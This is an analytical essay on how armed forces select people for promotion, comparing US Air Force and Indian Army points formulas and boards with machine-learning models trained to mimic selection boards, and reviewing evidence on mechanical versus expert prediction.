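A top rating under the quotas didn't guarantee promotion. The quotas first applied to 21,504 technical sergeants, of whom the service selected 5,109 for master sergeant. Air Force Times' *Hundreds were passed over for MSgt despite getting top quota ratings* (2016) reported that hundreds with the top two ratings were not selected. The 15 per cent quota should have limited those ratings to about 3,200 people, so there were enough places for all of them. But the service fills places by specialty, and that year it also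 counted test scores and a board's score.

### Staff and technical sergeants today

The Air Force still chooses its staff sergeants and technical sergeants by formula. The formula still includes tests, but the service began cutting seniority points in 2015 and had removed them by 2017. It also gave recent reports more weight, so that an airman with two reports got 60 per cent of the report points from the newer one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Enlisted promotion system changes continue with weighted factor adjustments*. It has since dropped the weights that depended on how many reports an airman had, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Changing Enlisted Promotion Recommendations to Favor Experience and Performance*.

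Reports now supply most of the points. In 2019 the average new staff sergeant had 345.67 points, of which 210.75 came from reports, about 67 from each test and less than one from decorations, according to Air Force Times' *Here are the airmen who just made staff sergeant* (2019). These averages don't measure how much the reports affected who was promoted. If most of the candidates who were not promoted also had about 210 points from reports, the tests still decided the outcome.

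An airman's chances of promotion also depend heavily on the year. The Air Force selected 48.79 per cent of eligible airmen for staff sergeant in 2019. The rate was 21.1 per cent in 2022 and 17.4 per cent in 2023 (Cohen, 2023, *Staff sergeant promotion rate hits lowest point since 1996*). It rose to 33.81 per cent in 2025 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force promotes over 12,500 senior airmen to staff sergeant*). In 2026 it was 31.86 per cent, or 12,671 of 39,774 airmen, and those selected had an average score of 365.18 (Air Force Personnel Center, *Air Force releases Staff Sergeant promotion cycle statistics*). The 2026 rate for technical sergeant was 26.56 per cent, with 6,668 selected (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force selects new technical sergeants with highest promotion rate since 2021*).

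Airmen surely didn't become so much worse between 2019 and 2023. The service chose to promote a smaller share of them.

The 2026 technical sergeant results also contained a mistake. After the Air Force released them, a member of the promotions team found that staff had marked the security forces' specialty test with an outdated scoring key. *Hard for everyone* (Jowers, 2026) reports that staff re-scored all 2,285 candidates and found that 135 of the 586 airmen selected, or 23 per cent, should not have been. Another 135 took their places. Officials blamed human error and said that no AI was involved. The wrong key affected a whole specialty at once, but because the scoring was mechanical, staff could repeat it and identify exactly who should have been selected.

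### Why the senior ranks went back to boards

The Air Force chose master sergeants by the points formula alone until 2015, when it added a board. Candidates for the two grades above already received a board score worth up to 450 points. People whom Keller and colleagues interviewed had seen gaps in the skills of new master sergeants, and RAND had recommended that the service study whether to add a board for them.

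The service announced a master sergeant evaluation board in December 2014, in *Master Sergeant Evaluation Board, SNCO Promotion Changes Coming in Spring 2015* (2014). Staff first scored everyone by the formula and sent the top 60 per cent in each specialty to the board. In specialties with 15 or fewer candidates, everyone with the minimum test scores went to the board. The board's score then replaced the points for reports, and staff added it to the other factors to produce the order of merit list.

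The service wanted a board because the formula measured performance badly, but it still used the formula to decide whose performance the board would review.

The screen lasted one year. Brig. Gen. Brian Kelly, then the Air Force's director of military force management policy, explained that after the first board, the service knew it could review everyone. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying that each technical sergeant could now have a review "on its own merit directly by the board". His explanation suggests that the screen was meant to limit the board's workload.

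Even after the screen was removed, the tests could outweigh the board. A panel's three members used the same 6-to-10 scale as officer boards, and staff multiplied their total by 15, so board scores ran from 270 to 450. Suppose all three members gave one candidate 8 and another 9. The second would lead by 45 points, but the first could overtake the second by scoring 23 points more on each of two tests.

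In 2019 the Air Force dropped promotion tests for the top three enlisted grades and left promotion decisions to boards. Kelly, by then a lieutenant general and head of personnel, said the change would make performance "the driving factor" and continue the service's work on transparency (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force ends promotion testing for E-7 and above*, 2019). The claim about transparency is hard to reconcile with Koplayy's finding that airmen couldn't interpret a board's score.

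Chief Master Sergeant Kaleth Wright, the service's senior enlisted leader, gave Air Force Times more practical reasons. He said that candidates for master sergeant had already proved they knew their trade, and that many airmen spent four to eight months studying for the tests. He also worried that you could "test your way into a promotion" as an average performer. When the Air Force recalculated five years of promotions to the top two grades using only board scores and decorations, it found that 15 to 20 per cent of those promoted would have missed out. Wright thought they perhaps shouldn't have been promoted.

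That conclusion assumes the board was right about them. In Alaska, Koplayy found that adding a board score worth 18 per cent of the points changed between 2 and 13 per cent of the promotions, and the service decided it didn't need the board. Fifty years later, removing a test worth about 17 per cent of the points changed 15 to 20 per cent of promotions, and the service decided it didn't need the test. Both exercises measured how much two lists differed, but neither followed the people on them to see who did better in the job.

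Some airmen told Air Force Times that the change would encourage favouritism. One said they tested poorly but had still valued the tests as a way to "control your own destiny" under bad leaders. Terry Stevens, a retired colonel who had worked in personnel, argued that boards choose better with more data and that an objective test makes it harder to promote a favourite. Wright accepted that boards couldn't remove all favouritism, but he trusted the service's choice of board members.

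### India's 95 marks and 5

India adopted its formula because officers didn't trust its boards' discretion. Hundreds had gone to court over lost promotions, according to DNA's *Govt to boot out nepotism from military*, and the government wanted to remove subjectivity and nepotism. Under the policy described in *Darshan Lal Chowdhary vs Union Of India & Ors* (Delhi High Court, Justice Nandrajog, 2012), from 1 January 2009 each candidate for colonel or above received up to 95 marks for confidential reports, courses, and honours and awards. The board could add up to 5 for "value judgment", which covered whatever the Army couldn't quantify.

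| Promotion to | Reports | Courses, honours and awards | Board's judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonel | 89 | 6 | 5 |
| Brigadier | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Major general | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| Lieutenant general | 92 | 3 | 5 |

*Officers' Promotion Policy in the Army* (Dahiya and Chadha, 2012) says that after the change, boards largely ignored an officer's word-of-mouth reputation, which they had considered before. That made the reports even more important, but they were inflated. Dahiya and Chadha estimate that 20 to 30 per cent of people in an organisation normally perform above average, yet most Indian officers were rated above average or outstanding. Many battalions had only half their authorised officers, and commanders feared that an officer given a low grade would stop trying. Dahiya and Chadha thought that only performance on courses still separated high achievers from the rest, but courses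 carried few marks.

When reports are so similar, the 5 judgment marks can matter more than their size suggests. Suppose officer A has 88.2 marks from the formula and officer B has 87.0. The board gives A 3.0 for judgment and B 4.5, so B finishes ahead by 91.5 to 91.2, although A led on everything the Army had quantified. If the cut line falls between them, the board's marks have decided that B is selected and A is not. If A had led by 6 marks, the board could not have changed the order, because it can give at most 5.

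In December 2010 the Ministry of Defence asked boards to record their reasons whenever a high or low judgment mark changed an officer's prospects of promotion, partly so that the government could defend the decision in court.

The marks still led to litigation. A board declined to select Lt. Col. Sandeep Kumar for colonel in 2020, and a tribunal later found that he would have been promoted if his judgment marks had been proportionate, presumably to his other marks. The government challenged that ruling, and the two sides agreed to a fresh hearing by a new board that would ignore the original judgment marks, according to the Delhi High Court's *Union of India & Ors. versus Lt Col Sandeep Kumar* (2025).

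### New weights, different generals

The Army revised its formula in January 2011, after a review that it said drew on feedback from the service. The board's judgment still counted for 5 of the 100 marks, but for promotion to lieutenant general, reports from an officer's time as a colonel now counted for 6. Gallantry awards kept their marks, while awards for distinguished service lost theirs. A board could consider distinguished service only within its 5 judgment marks.

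The ministry had broadly agreed to the changes but wanted corrections, and it had told the Army not to use them before 1 April. It repeated this on 6 January, but the next day a board used the new weights to choose lieutenant generals. Two of the major generals it passed over, Darshan Lal Chowdhary and V.S.S. Goudar, went to court. Under the old formula, their distinguished service awards would have earned them 1.35 and 2 marks, which they argued would have been enough for promotion.

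Ministry officials knew the board had broken the rules. The Defence Secretary advised against cancelling its results because that would damage the credibility of a board made up of the Army's top generals. The minister approved the promotions. In November 2012 the High Court threw out the board's proceedings and ordered a new one under the old weights.

The officers who wrote the weights now had some of the discretion over who became a lieutenant general, and here they used it before the ministry had approved the change. But the candidates could point to the exact rule that had changed and say how many marks they had lost because of it.

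### Old reports in a new competition

A formula can also carry an old unfairness forward, as in *Lt. Col. Pooja Pal and others versus Union of India and others*, which the Supreme Court of India decided on 24 March 2026. The case concerned a different board, which chooses the short-service officers who may stay on with a permanent commission. Under a 2012 policy, that board uses the same split of 75 marks for reports, 10 for courses, 5 for honours, 5 for sport and special achievements, and 5 for the board's judgment.

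About 73 officers, most of them women, brought the appeals. Until February 2020, Army policy barred women from permanent commissions except in the legal and education branches, and superiors had written all the reports in question before then. Reports use a scale from 1 to 9, and superiors could give only a limited number of 9s. The court found that superiors had saved the 9s for men, whose careers depended on them, and had routinely given women middling grades that seemed to do no harm. The women then had to compete with the men on those grades. In the first group considered, only 34.4 per cent of the women succeeded, and in the second, only 27.27 per cent.

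The Army replied that the board couldn't have discriminated, because staff had removed names and other identifying details from the files. The court answered that the superiors who wrote the reports had known whom they were grading. It compared hiding names at the end to adjusting a camera's lens to improve a picture taken much earlier. Anonymity may even have made the problem harder to correct. The policy told board members to allow for strict or generous reporting, but they could hardly allow for a bias against women if they didn't know which candidates were women.

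A tribunal had earlier found no sign of careless grading. It found that 87.21 per cent of the women's overall grades were 8s and 11.71 per cent were 9s. But when almost every grade is an 8 or a 9, a few 9s make a large difference. If average grades convert to marks in simple proportion, an officer with ten reports gains 0.83 marks when one 8 becomes a 9. Some of the women had missed the cut line by less than 0.5 marks.

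The court found that the 5 judgment marks were also biased. Members were supposed to consider the courses an officer had attended and the posts she had held, but the Army had kept women out of an important command course and given them fewer of the posts that prepare officers for promotion. The bias therefore affected these marks through the same records that had distorted the mechanical part of the score. The court rejected a similar complaint about the 10 marks for courses, since these depended only on an officer's average result.

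The court didn't estimate how many marks each woman had lost. It relied on the incentives facing their superiors, its own findings in an earlier case about the same practice, and the Army's failure to dispute the unequal opportunities. This showed that the comparison was unfair, but not who would have succeeded in a fair one. The court therefore ordered permanent commissions for the women still serving who had scored at least 60 per cent, subject to medical and disciplinary checks, and told the Army to review its grading for future groups. Nobody could re-mark ten years of reports in the way the US Air Force could re-mark its tests to correct its wrong scoring key.

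### Who gets the top grades

The US Air Force and the Indian Army both limit the number of top grades. Without a limit, the grades stop separating good officers from average ones. But the limit also makes top grades scarce, and superiors may give them to whoever needs them most. An American commander with 20 eligible airmen, for example, may have one "promote now" rating to award. He could give it to the best performer or to a slightly weaker one who is close to the cut line, and it would be worth the same number of points either way.

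Dahiya and Chadha argue that if India's army chief thinks a major general is unfit for higher rank, he should block the promotion by giving the officer a suitably low grade and explaining why in the report. They think the courts would be unlikely to overturn such a report. They also describe how officers with connections have had bad reports removed after complaining about them. In both cases someone uses discretion before the board meets, and the formula then adds up whatever is left in the file.

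## How a model learns to score records as a board would

Air Force researchers designed their points formula for sergeants in 1968 by choosing weights that reproduced the rankings of a group of human judges. A trained model learns from past judgements in much the same way, but it can use far more of them, and it can use the wording of a report as well as its numbers. The Army trained its command algorithm on about 300,000 evaluations. Developers usually measure such a model by how closely its scores match people's scores. A close match shows that the model can imitate a board, but the board's judgements may have been wrong.

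### How the Army built AutoCSL

The Army used to assess its future battalion commanders twice. Boards read the files of eligible officers to decide whom to invite to the Command Assessment Program, which then put the invitees through its own tests and another panel. Al Eggerton, a senior personnel official, asked whether automation could spare senior officers from running two boards. Kristin Saling, who led the innovation team at Human Resources Command, gave the job to Tom Malejko, a data scientist who specialises in text. DefenseScoop reports that Malejko named the result AutoCSL, after the centralized selection list that the boards produced.

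The team first trained a model on about 140,000 evaluations for a dry run, in which it planned to rank about 1,800 officers' records, according to Federal News Network's *Army pilots using AI to streamline selection boards*. By 2023 the training data had roughly doubled.

Malejko's team first worked out which parts of an evaluation report board members typically look at. It settled on three and dropped the rest:

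- the senior rater's narrative, several hundred characters of free text that usually follow a rigid pattern
- the senior rater's box check, which can put at most 49 per cent of officers in the top box
- the box check by the rater, the officer's immediate supervisor, which has a cap of its own

The team also kept each officer's branch, race and gender, but used them only to check the scores for bias afterwards, not to train the model.

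Malejko chose a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts reports with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the senior rater ticked the top box, and the next whether the narrative contains a phrase such as "best major in the brigade". Software first has to turn the text into numbers, for example by recording which phrases appear in it. The tree gives a new report the average score of past reports with the same answers.

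The software finds the questions by trying many ways of splitting the past evaluations, keeping the one that best separates high scores from low ones, and repeating the process within each group. A single tree that keeps splitting ends up with tiny groups and fits coincidences, such as two excellent officers whose reports both happened to mention Alaska. A random forest grows many trees, each from a random sample of the evaluations and with a random choice of questions available at each split, and averages their scores. If three trees give a report 4.4, 5.0 and 4.7, the forest gives it 4.7. Averaging reduces the effect of a coincidence that distorts one tree's score, because the coincidence is missing from most of the others.

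The random forest is an older and simpler technique than generative AI and produces only a score, although DefenseScoop lists it among generative AI models. Malejko called it "relatively naive" beside ChatGPT. He wanted staff to be able to see why a report got its score, and Saling said it was nearly as accurate as more complex models. Being able to explain the scores also helped win over senior leaders. The model doesn't learn while in use, so staff planned to retrain it each year on the latest reports to help it recognise new terms and new kinds of unit.

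In the summer of 2023 the team ran AutoCSL on a Thursday night and sent the ranked list to the Army's branches, which had Friday morning to suggest changes. Leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions, adding officers they thought the algorithm had overlooked. That is few, but in one morning the branches could probably do little more than suggest officers they already had in mind. The algorithm replaced eight boards, according to DVIDS, though career managers and the commanding general still reviewed the list. The invitees then went through five days of assessment, and a final panel read their whole records.

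### What 96.4 per cent leaves out

Malejko said AutoCSL scored 96.4 per cent of individual evaluations within half a point of a human score. How good that is depends on the scale and on how widely the human scores vary, and neither DefenseScoop nor DVIDS gives those details. If reviewers gave nearly every report between 4 and 5, a program that gave every report 4.5 would almost always be within half a point, but it could not rank anyone. It also matters whether the team calculated the figure on evaluations it had kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on reports it trained on by fitting their peculiarities.

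The figure is for single evaluations, whereas the Army has to rank officers. Suppose each officer has ten evaluations and the model's errors are independent of one another. The share of officers with at least one report scored more than half a point off is then

1 − 0.964¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

or about 31 per cent. In a field of 1,800, the size of the dry run, that is about 550 people.

Most of these officers would come to little harm. If the model averages the ten scores, an error of one point on one report moves the average by a tenth of a point, which matters only near the cut line. Errors do more harm when they fall on the same officer. If the model misreads the way one branch writes its reports, it will probably make the same mistake on most of an officer's ten, and averaging won't remove it. In the extreme case, all the errors would fall on 3.6 per cent of the field, about 65 of 1,800 officers,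 and the model would get every one of their reports wrong. The year in which the algorithm passed over military intelligence officers looks more like this case.

The Army also said that AutoCSL produced roughly as many invitations as the boards had. That is weak evidence of agreement, since the Army can change the number of invitations by moving the cut line. A more useful figure would be how many of AutoCSL's invitees the boards would also have invited. Federal News Network reported that the Army planned to run the pilot alongside traditional boards, compare the results and put the program into use the next year if all went well. The program did go into use, but neither DefenseScoop's account nor the Army's own includes that figure.

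### The special operations network

Newton and Masaitis do report how far their model's choices overlapped with a panel's, though on a much smaller scale. They used the results of the 2020 Air Force special operations panel, which scored records from 6 to 10 and needed 160 candidates for command. They left out the text of performance reports and used a personnel database with 177 columns, such as aircraft flown, military schooling and early promotion. After removing redundant columns and setting the demographic ones aside, they had 75. They also dropped the special tactics officers, whose careers follow a different timetable and who had made the model less accurate. That left 332 flying officers.

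Their model was a neural network, which is a chain of weighted sums. Each of the 53 units in its first layer multiplied the 75 inputs by its own weights, added the products and passed on the total, or zero if the total was negative. A second layer of 53 units did the same with the first layer's results, and a final unit combined the second layer's results into a score. In training, software repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the network's scores and the panel's.

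Newton and Masaitis set aside 83 records for testing, so the network had to learn nearly 7,000 weights from 249 officers. A network with so many weights and so few training records can fit those records closely and still do badly on new ones. To guard against this, they stopped training once further rounds no longer helped.

On the 83 test records, the network's scores were off by 0.145 points on average and by 0.666 at most. It picked 38 of the 43 officers the panel had selected and none of the 40 the panel had turned down, so it agreed with the panel on 78 of the 83 records, or 94 per cent. Newton and Masaitis refitted the network more than 100 times to check that the result wasn't luck, and the average error almost always stayed below 0.185.

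The network sometimes picks a bad officer as well as missing a good one, although these results make it look more cautious. The panel and the network each chose 160 officers from the whole list of 332, which includes the 249 whose records the network had trained on. For every officer the panel chose and the network missed, the network must therefore have chosen one the panel did not.

| | Test records (83) | Training records (249) | Whole list (332) |
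| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers the panel selected | 43 | 117 | 160 |
| Officers the network selected | 38 | 122 | 160 |

The network selected 122 officers from the training records and the panel selected 117, so the network must have selected at least five whom the panel had turned down. By the panel's standard these are false selections, and they took the places of the five officers the network missed in the test set. The test results don't include these false selections because the officers happened to be in the training set.

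If the command used the network on a new list, every record would be new to it. If it still missed 5 in every 43 of the panel's choices, it would leave out about 19 of the panel's 160 and select as many other officers instead. The test is also small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 97 per cent.

The records also all came from one panel in one year. Newton and Masaitis suggest training the network on earlier years and testing it on the current one, which would be a harder test and much closer to real use. The command has added screening events since 2020, and a network trained on the old data would not account for them.

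### Scoring the words

Newton and Masaitis avoided using text because the language of Air Force reports is often cryptic. For example, a supervisor may rank someone first among a number of majors, but the guidelines for such statements change from year to year. They thought it would be daunting to teach a model what each statement was worth.

In RAND's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (2021), Schulker, Lim and colleagues gave standard learning algorithms a large sample of performance narratives, labelled to show which ones described the best officers. The algorithms picked up known signals of quality without anyone programming them in. Digitising the older reports was a bigger obstacle than training the algorithms.

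The method in *The Personnel Records Scoring System* is simple enough for Air Force analysts to build quickly. They break the text into terms, record which terms each file contains, and fit weights to past board decisions. The result is close to a formula that gives points for phrases. RAND found that these models predicted about as well as deep learning, the family of methods that includes the special operations network. People can also read the models' weights directly, and the terms that mattered were ones expert raters would recognise. RAND thinks the method works because report-writers use such constrained language, something like a code that a program can learn.

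When Hyde and colleagues updated the tool in 2025, they found that some features of a record matter for promotion throughout a career, while the importance of others changes with seniority. A model trained on promotions to one grade may therefore do worse on promotions to the next. They also suggest using the tool to give personnel automated feedback. Airmen would probably welcome it, but their supervisors would learn which phrases raise a score and could start putting them in every report. The phrases would then no longer distinguish candidates, which is what happened to the Air Force's top ratings before it introduced quotas.

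People who use these reports disagree about how much the narratives reveal. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, interviewed 19 promotion board members and 31 serving officers. The board members said the reports gave them enough information to decide whom to recommend. Some officers said misused or overused narrative could hide where someone needed to improve. A model trained on the board members' scores can't recover information that the reports leave out.

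*Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences* (Campion, Campion and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed figures, for applicants to the Air Force's Officer Training School in 2019. Boards of three colonels had scored each application, which included aptitude tests, grades, past jobs, an essay and letters of reference. The researchers used software to sort the words in each part of the application into categories, then gave the applicant one point for every category that appeared. This text score measures how many different things an applicant mentions. It ignores repetition, because the researchers had found that counting it made the predictions worse.

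They combined these text scores with the aptitude tests, the applicant's latest grade average and the number of past jobs. The predictions correlated with the boards' scores at 0.62 for flying jobs and 0.46 for other jobs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For applicants they had not used to fit the model, the correlations fell to about 0.55 and 0.44.

Campion and colleagues had aimed for a correlation of 0.60, roughly the level at which two human raters agree. In an earlier study of similar boards, individual raters correlated at 0.61. This target is lenient because the model predicts the combined score of three people, which is more reliable than any one person's. If two raters correlate at 0.61, the standard formula implies that one more rater would correlate at about 0.71 with the combined score of three others, and a second board of three would correlate with the first at about 0.82.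 By this standard, both models matched the board's scores less closely than one additional colonel would have.

### How a copy can beat the judge

A model may also disagree with a reviewer because the reviewer made a mistake. Saling's team examined the evaluations that AutoCSL and the human reviewer had scored very differently, and in several cases decided that the model's score was fairer. Some reviewers had missed something, some were unusually harsh, and some had marked an officer down because the officer's supervisor wrote badly.

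Psychologists have studied this effect for decades. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. All 861 patients had a clear diagnosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scales that best reproduced that person's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31.

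The copy did slightly better because it dropped the psychologist's day-to-day inconsistency, the gain that Dawes later expected from formulas fitted to experts' ratings.

Goldberg also worked out when a copy will win. The model's advantage over the judge, measured as a difference in correlation, is

*G* × *D* × (1 − *J*) − *C* × √(1 − *D*²) × √(1 − *J*²)

Here *D* is how well the best weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnosis, and *J* is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. *G* is how closely those two weighted sums agree. *C* is how well the judge's ratings capture what the weighted sums miss.

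The first half of the expression measures the model's gain from leaving out the judge's inconsistency, and the second half measures its loss from leaving out the judge's good hunches. For the typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.072 and the loss about 0.045, so the model did better than the psychologist by roughly 0.03.

The advantage disappeared when Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings. The average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a model of the average at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model could remove little more, and it still left out the psychologists' hunches.

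A selection board also averages, in effect, the judgments of several people, so a model that copies it has less room to improve on it. Three colonels score each application for officer training, which removes some of the inconsistency of a single judge, but less than averaging 29 judges would. The special operations panel has about 15 members and presumably removes more. On a Navy board, most members vote after hearing one colleague's briefing, so the board may behave more like a single judge than its size suggests.

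*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that modelling a judge will improve judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed the research and found that the models' predictions were usually similar to the experts', though in three studies the models improved companies' production decisions. The benefit is small, and this research mostly concerns simple weighted sums. A random forest or neural network can follow a judge's subtler patterns and so keep more of the good hunches, but it can also learn more of the judge's chance errors.

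Goldberg's figures also show that an organisation loses accuracy when it has only judgements to learn from. Weights fitted to the actual diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46, well above that of the typical psychologist or the typical copy.

### Language models as scorers

Instead of counting phrases, some newer systems use a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. In *When LLM meets Fuzzy-TOPSIS for Personnel Selection through Automated Profile Analysis*, Hoque, Karim and colleagues (2026) used a small one, DistilRoBERTa, to rate software engineers. Three senior professionals scored 100 LinkedIn profiles from 1 to 5 on experience, education, skills, self-description and overall quality. The researchers grouped the scores into poor, fair and excellent, and trained the model to predict the group. It put up to 91 per cent of samples in the same group as the experts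 had. The researchers then ranked the candidates by how close each came to an ideal candidate.

The model got 91 per cent right, compared with about a third for guessing, but the data came from only 100 people, which is a very small sample. The researchers expanded it to 10,000 samples for each attribute by swapping synonyms, paraphrasing and adding context, which makes about 100 versions of each person's profile. Their paper lists this step before the split into training and test data. If they worked in that order, the test data probably included reworded versions of profiles used in training, and the model could have scored well by matching them. Keeping every version of a person's profile on the same side of the split would test whether the model can score people who were not in its training data.

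Once trained, a classifier like DistilRoBERTa gives the same text the same score every time, but a chatbot may not, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. This can bring back the noise that a rule is meant to remove. A chatbot's scores can also change if somebody rewords the instructions or the supplier updates the model. An employer can turn the randomness down or average several runs. It can also measure the problem fairly easily by scoring last year's files several times and counting how many candidates cross the cut line between runs.

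Bias needs a separate check, because a language model can consistently favour the same people. AutoCSL learned only from Army reports and the scores people gave them. A language model also learns associations from its general training text, including those between names or colleges and ability, so it could introduce a bias that the board never had. An employer can test for this by changing only the name on a file, or can leave names out, as the Army does in its scoring software for sergeants.

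### Errors that the judges share

Averaging several judges' scores does not remove an error they all make, and neither does copying one judge's scores. In the special operations data, officers who flew the AC-130 gunship scored lower on average than officers from the other flying communities. Graduates of the Air Force Academy scored slightly higher than those who had trained as officers at other universities. Newton and Masaitis note that neither factor necessarily indicates anything about performance, but both were significant in the network's scores as well as the panel's. The scores can't show whether the gunship officers were weaker or the panel undervalued what they did.

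Newton and Masaitis found no significant difference by race or gender in either set of scores. But only 13 of the 332 officers were women, so in a simple comparison a gender gap would be significant only if it were larger than about half a standard deviation, which is a big difference. They acknowledge that they would need more women and minority officers to be confident. They also say that their process "does not remove bias from the board".

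Keeping race and gender out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Saling said that women and minority officers in the Army had weaker files on average than white men. More of the white men were in armour, infantry and other prestigious command posts. That might explain part of the gap, but the Army didn't have enough information to say how much. A model that learns from those files will pass on any unfairness in them, as the Indian Army's formula did with women's old reports.

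The choice of inputs can widen or narrow the gap between racial groups' predicted scores. When Campion and colleagues predicted board scores for non-flying jobs from aptitude tests alone, Black applicants' predicted scores were 0.75 standard deviations below white applicants'. Adding the text scores cut the gap to 0.44. For flying jobs, adding them reduced the gap only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74. Schulker, Lim and colleagues thought that concerns about fairness, privacy and explanation would be greatest if the Air Force used its model's scores for decisions that alter careers.

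RAND's tool learned from earlier career outcomes such as promotions, which boards had decided. Hyde and colleagues describe it as "an objective benchmark" for checking the decisions of raters and development teams. It is certainly consistent, but it reflects what earlier boards did, so a new board that departs from it may be right to do so.

Goldberg could check his psychologists' judgments against diagnoses, but no armed force has a record of which majors should have been selected. When AutoCSL and a reviewer disagreed, Saling's team judged which score was fairer, but that was only another opinion. Because the team concentrated on disagreements, it was also unlikely to notice mistakes that the model and the reviewers shared.

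An armed force could learn more by having two boards score the same files separately. If the second board chose only 90 per cent of the officers the first had chosen, a model that matched the first board's choices 94 per cent of the time would probably have learned some of that board's quirks along with its standards. Even two boards that agreed completely could both be wrong, so the force also has to track how the people they select perform. Campion and colleagues did this for the officer trainees, and found that the text scores helped to predict performance in training even after controlling for the board's score.

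## Whether scoring rules choose better people than boards do

Boards, points formulas and trained models all forecast how candidates will do in a job. One way to compare them is to measure how well the people they choose later perform. Psychologists express the result as predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores at selection and a later measure of their performance. A validity of 0 means the scores were useless for predicting performance, and 1 means they predicted it perfectly.

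Real validities are well below 1. In the best-known comparison for job performance, the average validity was 0.28 for experts and 0.44 for formulas. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who picks the higher-scoring of two random candidates will get the better performer 59 per cent of the time with a validity of 0.28, and between 64 and 65 per cent of the time with a validity of 0.44, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

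### The same information, combined in two ways

That comparison is a meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, which pooled the results of 17 earlier studies with 25 samples of workers and students. Each study tested how well experts' overall judgement and a formula predicted the same outcome. With one partial exception, the experts had all the information the formula used, and in many cases they had more.

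| Outcome | Samples | Experts' judgement | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, weights reused on a new group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Student grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula has two columns because of overfitting, which means that weights fitted to one group do less well on the next. The last column estimates how well the fitted weights would do on a new group. The column before it estimates how well the formula would do with the best weights for the whole population, which an organisation could approach as it collected more data.

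Kuncel and colleagues say that the formula improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50 per cent, taking its validity as 0.44. If its validity is 0.40, the improvement is 43 per cent, or about four more correct picks in every 100 choices between two candidates. This gain is modest, but an employer can get it without collecting any new information.

Five of the nine job-performance samples used the kind of formula Dawes recommended, with equal weights that were not fitted to any data. These results are perhaps the most convincing in the paper, because they need no correction for overfitting. The formula did better than the assessors in all five, by 0.07 to 0.12, and averaged about 0.32 against their 0.22. In one of the other four samples, which had only 35 people, the formula scored 0.78 and the assessors 0.35, a result that is hard to take at face value.

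Advancement is the outcome closest to military promotion, and the formula's lead on it disappears when its weights are reused on a new group. The lead also disappears for the mixed set of academic results. In one sample of 38 graduate students, the faculty's ratings beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54.

At least three of the samples were military. In US Navy research from 1947, interviewers who could see candidates' test scores predicted grades with a validity of 0.41, compared with 0.50 for a formula. In a study of 193 potential women officers, validity was 0.38 for the assessors' group judgement and 0.47 for a formula. In a study of 47 military recruiters, the figures were 0.30 and 0.39. The formula's validity was 0.09 higher each time, before any allowance for overfitting. All three studies predicted results in study or training, so they are weak evidence about who will make a good colonel.

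### Why the comparison may be unfair to experts

Researchers can measure job performance only for people who were hired. When an employer hires the top scorers, their scores are bunched together, and the correlation between score and performance is lower among them than it would have been among all the applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. Kuncel and colleagues didn't have the data to correct for it, but they thought a correction would only have increased the formula's lead.

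The comparison may be unfair to the experts if their own ratings decided who was hired, because those ratings then vary least among the people hired. Suppose that an expert and a formula each have a validity of 0.40 among all applicants, that their scores correlate at 0.6, and that the employer hires the 30 per cent whom the expert rates highest. Among the people hired, the expert's validity falls to about 0.22 and the formula's to 0.28. A distortion of that size wouldn't explain the whole gap between experts and formulas in predicting job performance, but it could explain a good part of it wherever the experts had done the hiring.

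Psychologists have since argued about how to make such corrections. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, by Sackett and colleagues, describes flaws in how earlier meta-analyses of selection tools applied them. Sackett and colleagues argue that the usual corrections exaggerate how well selection tools predict performance, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the main US society of workplace psychologists. One reply, *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025), calls for careful corrections across every tool being compared. The dispute does not affect Kuncel and colleagues' figures, because they made no such correction, but it does suggest caution about any claim to know whether a correction would raise or lower them.

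Reviews of other evidence also favour formulas, as the meta-analysis does, but not in every case. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) conclude that in choosing staff and students, mechanical combination "matches or outperforms" holistic combination.

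### When managers overrule a test

The experts in these studies mostly made forecasts for comparison with a formula. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines managers who could see a test score and could ignore it. They worked at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red.

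The companies introduced the test at different sites at different times, which let the researchers compare hires with and without it. Workers stayed about 25 per cent longer when managers had the test results. The managers still made the choice, so this is evidence for adding a test to human judgement.

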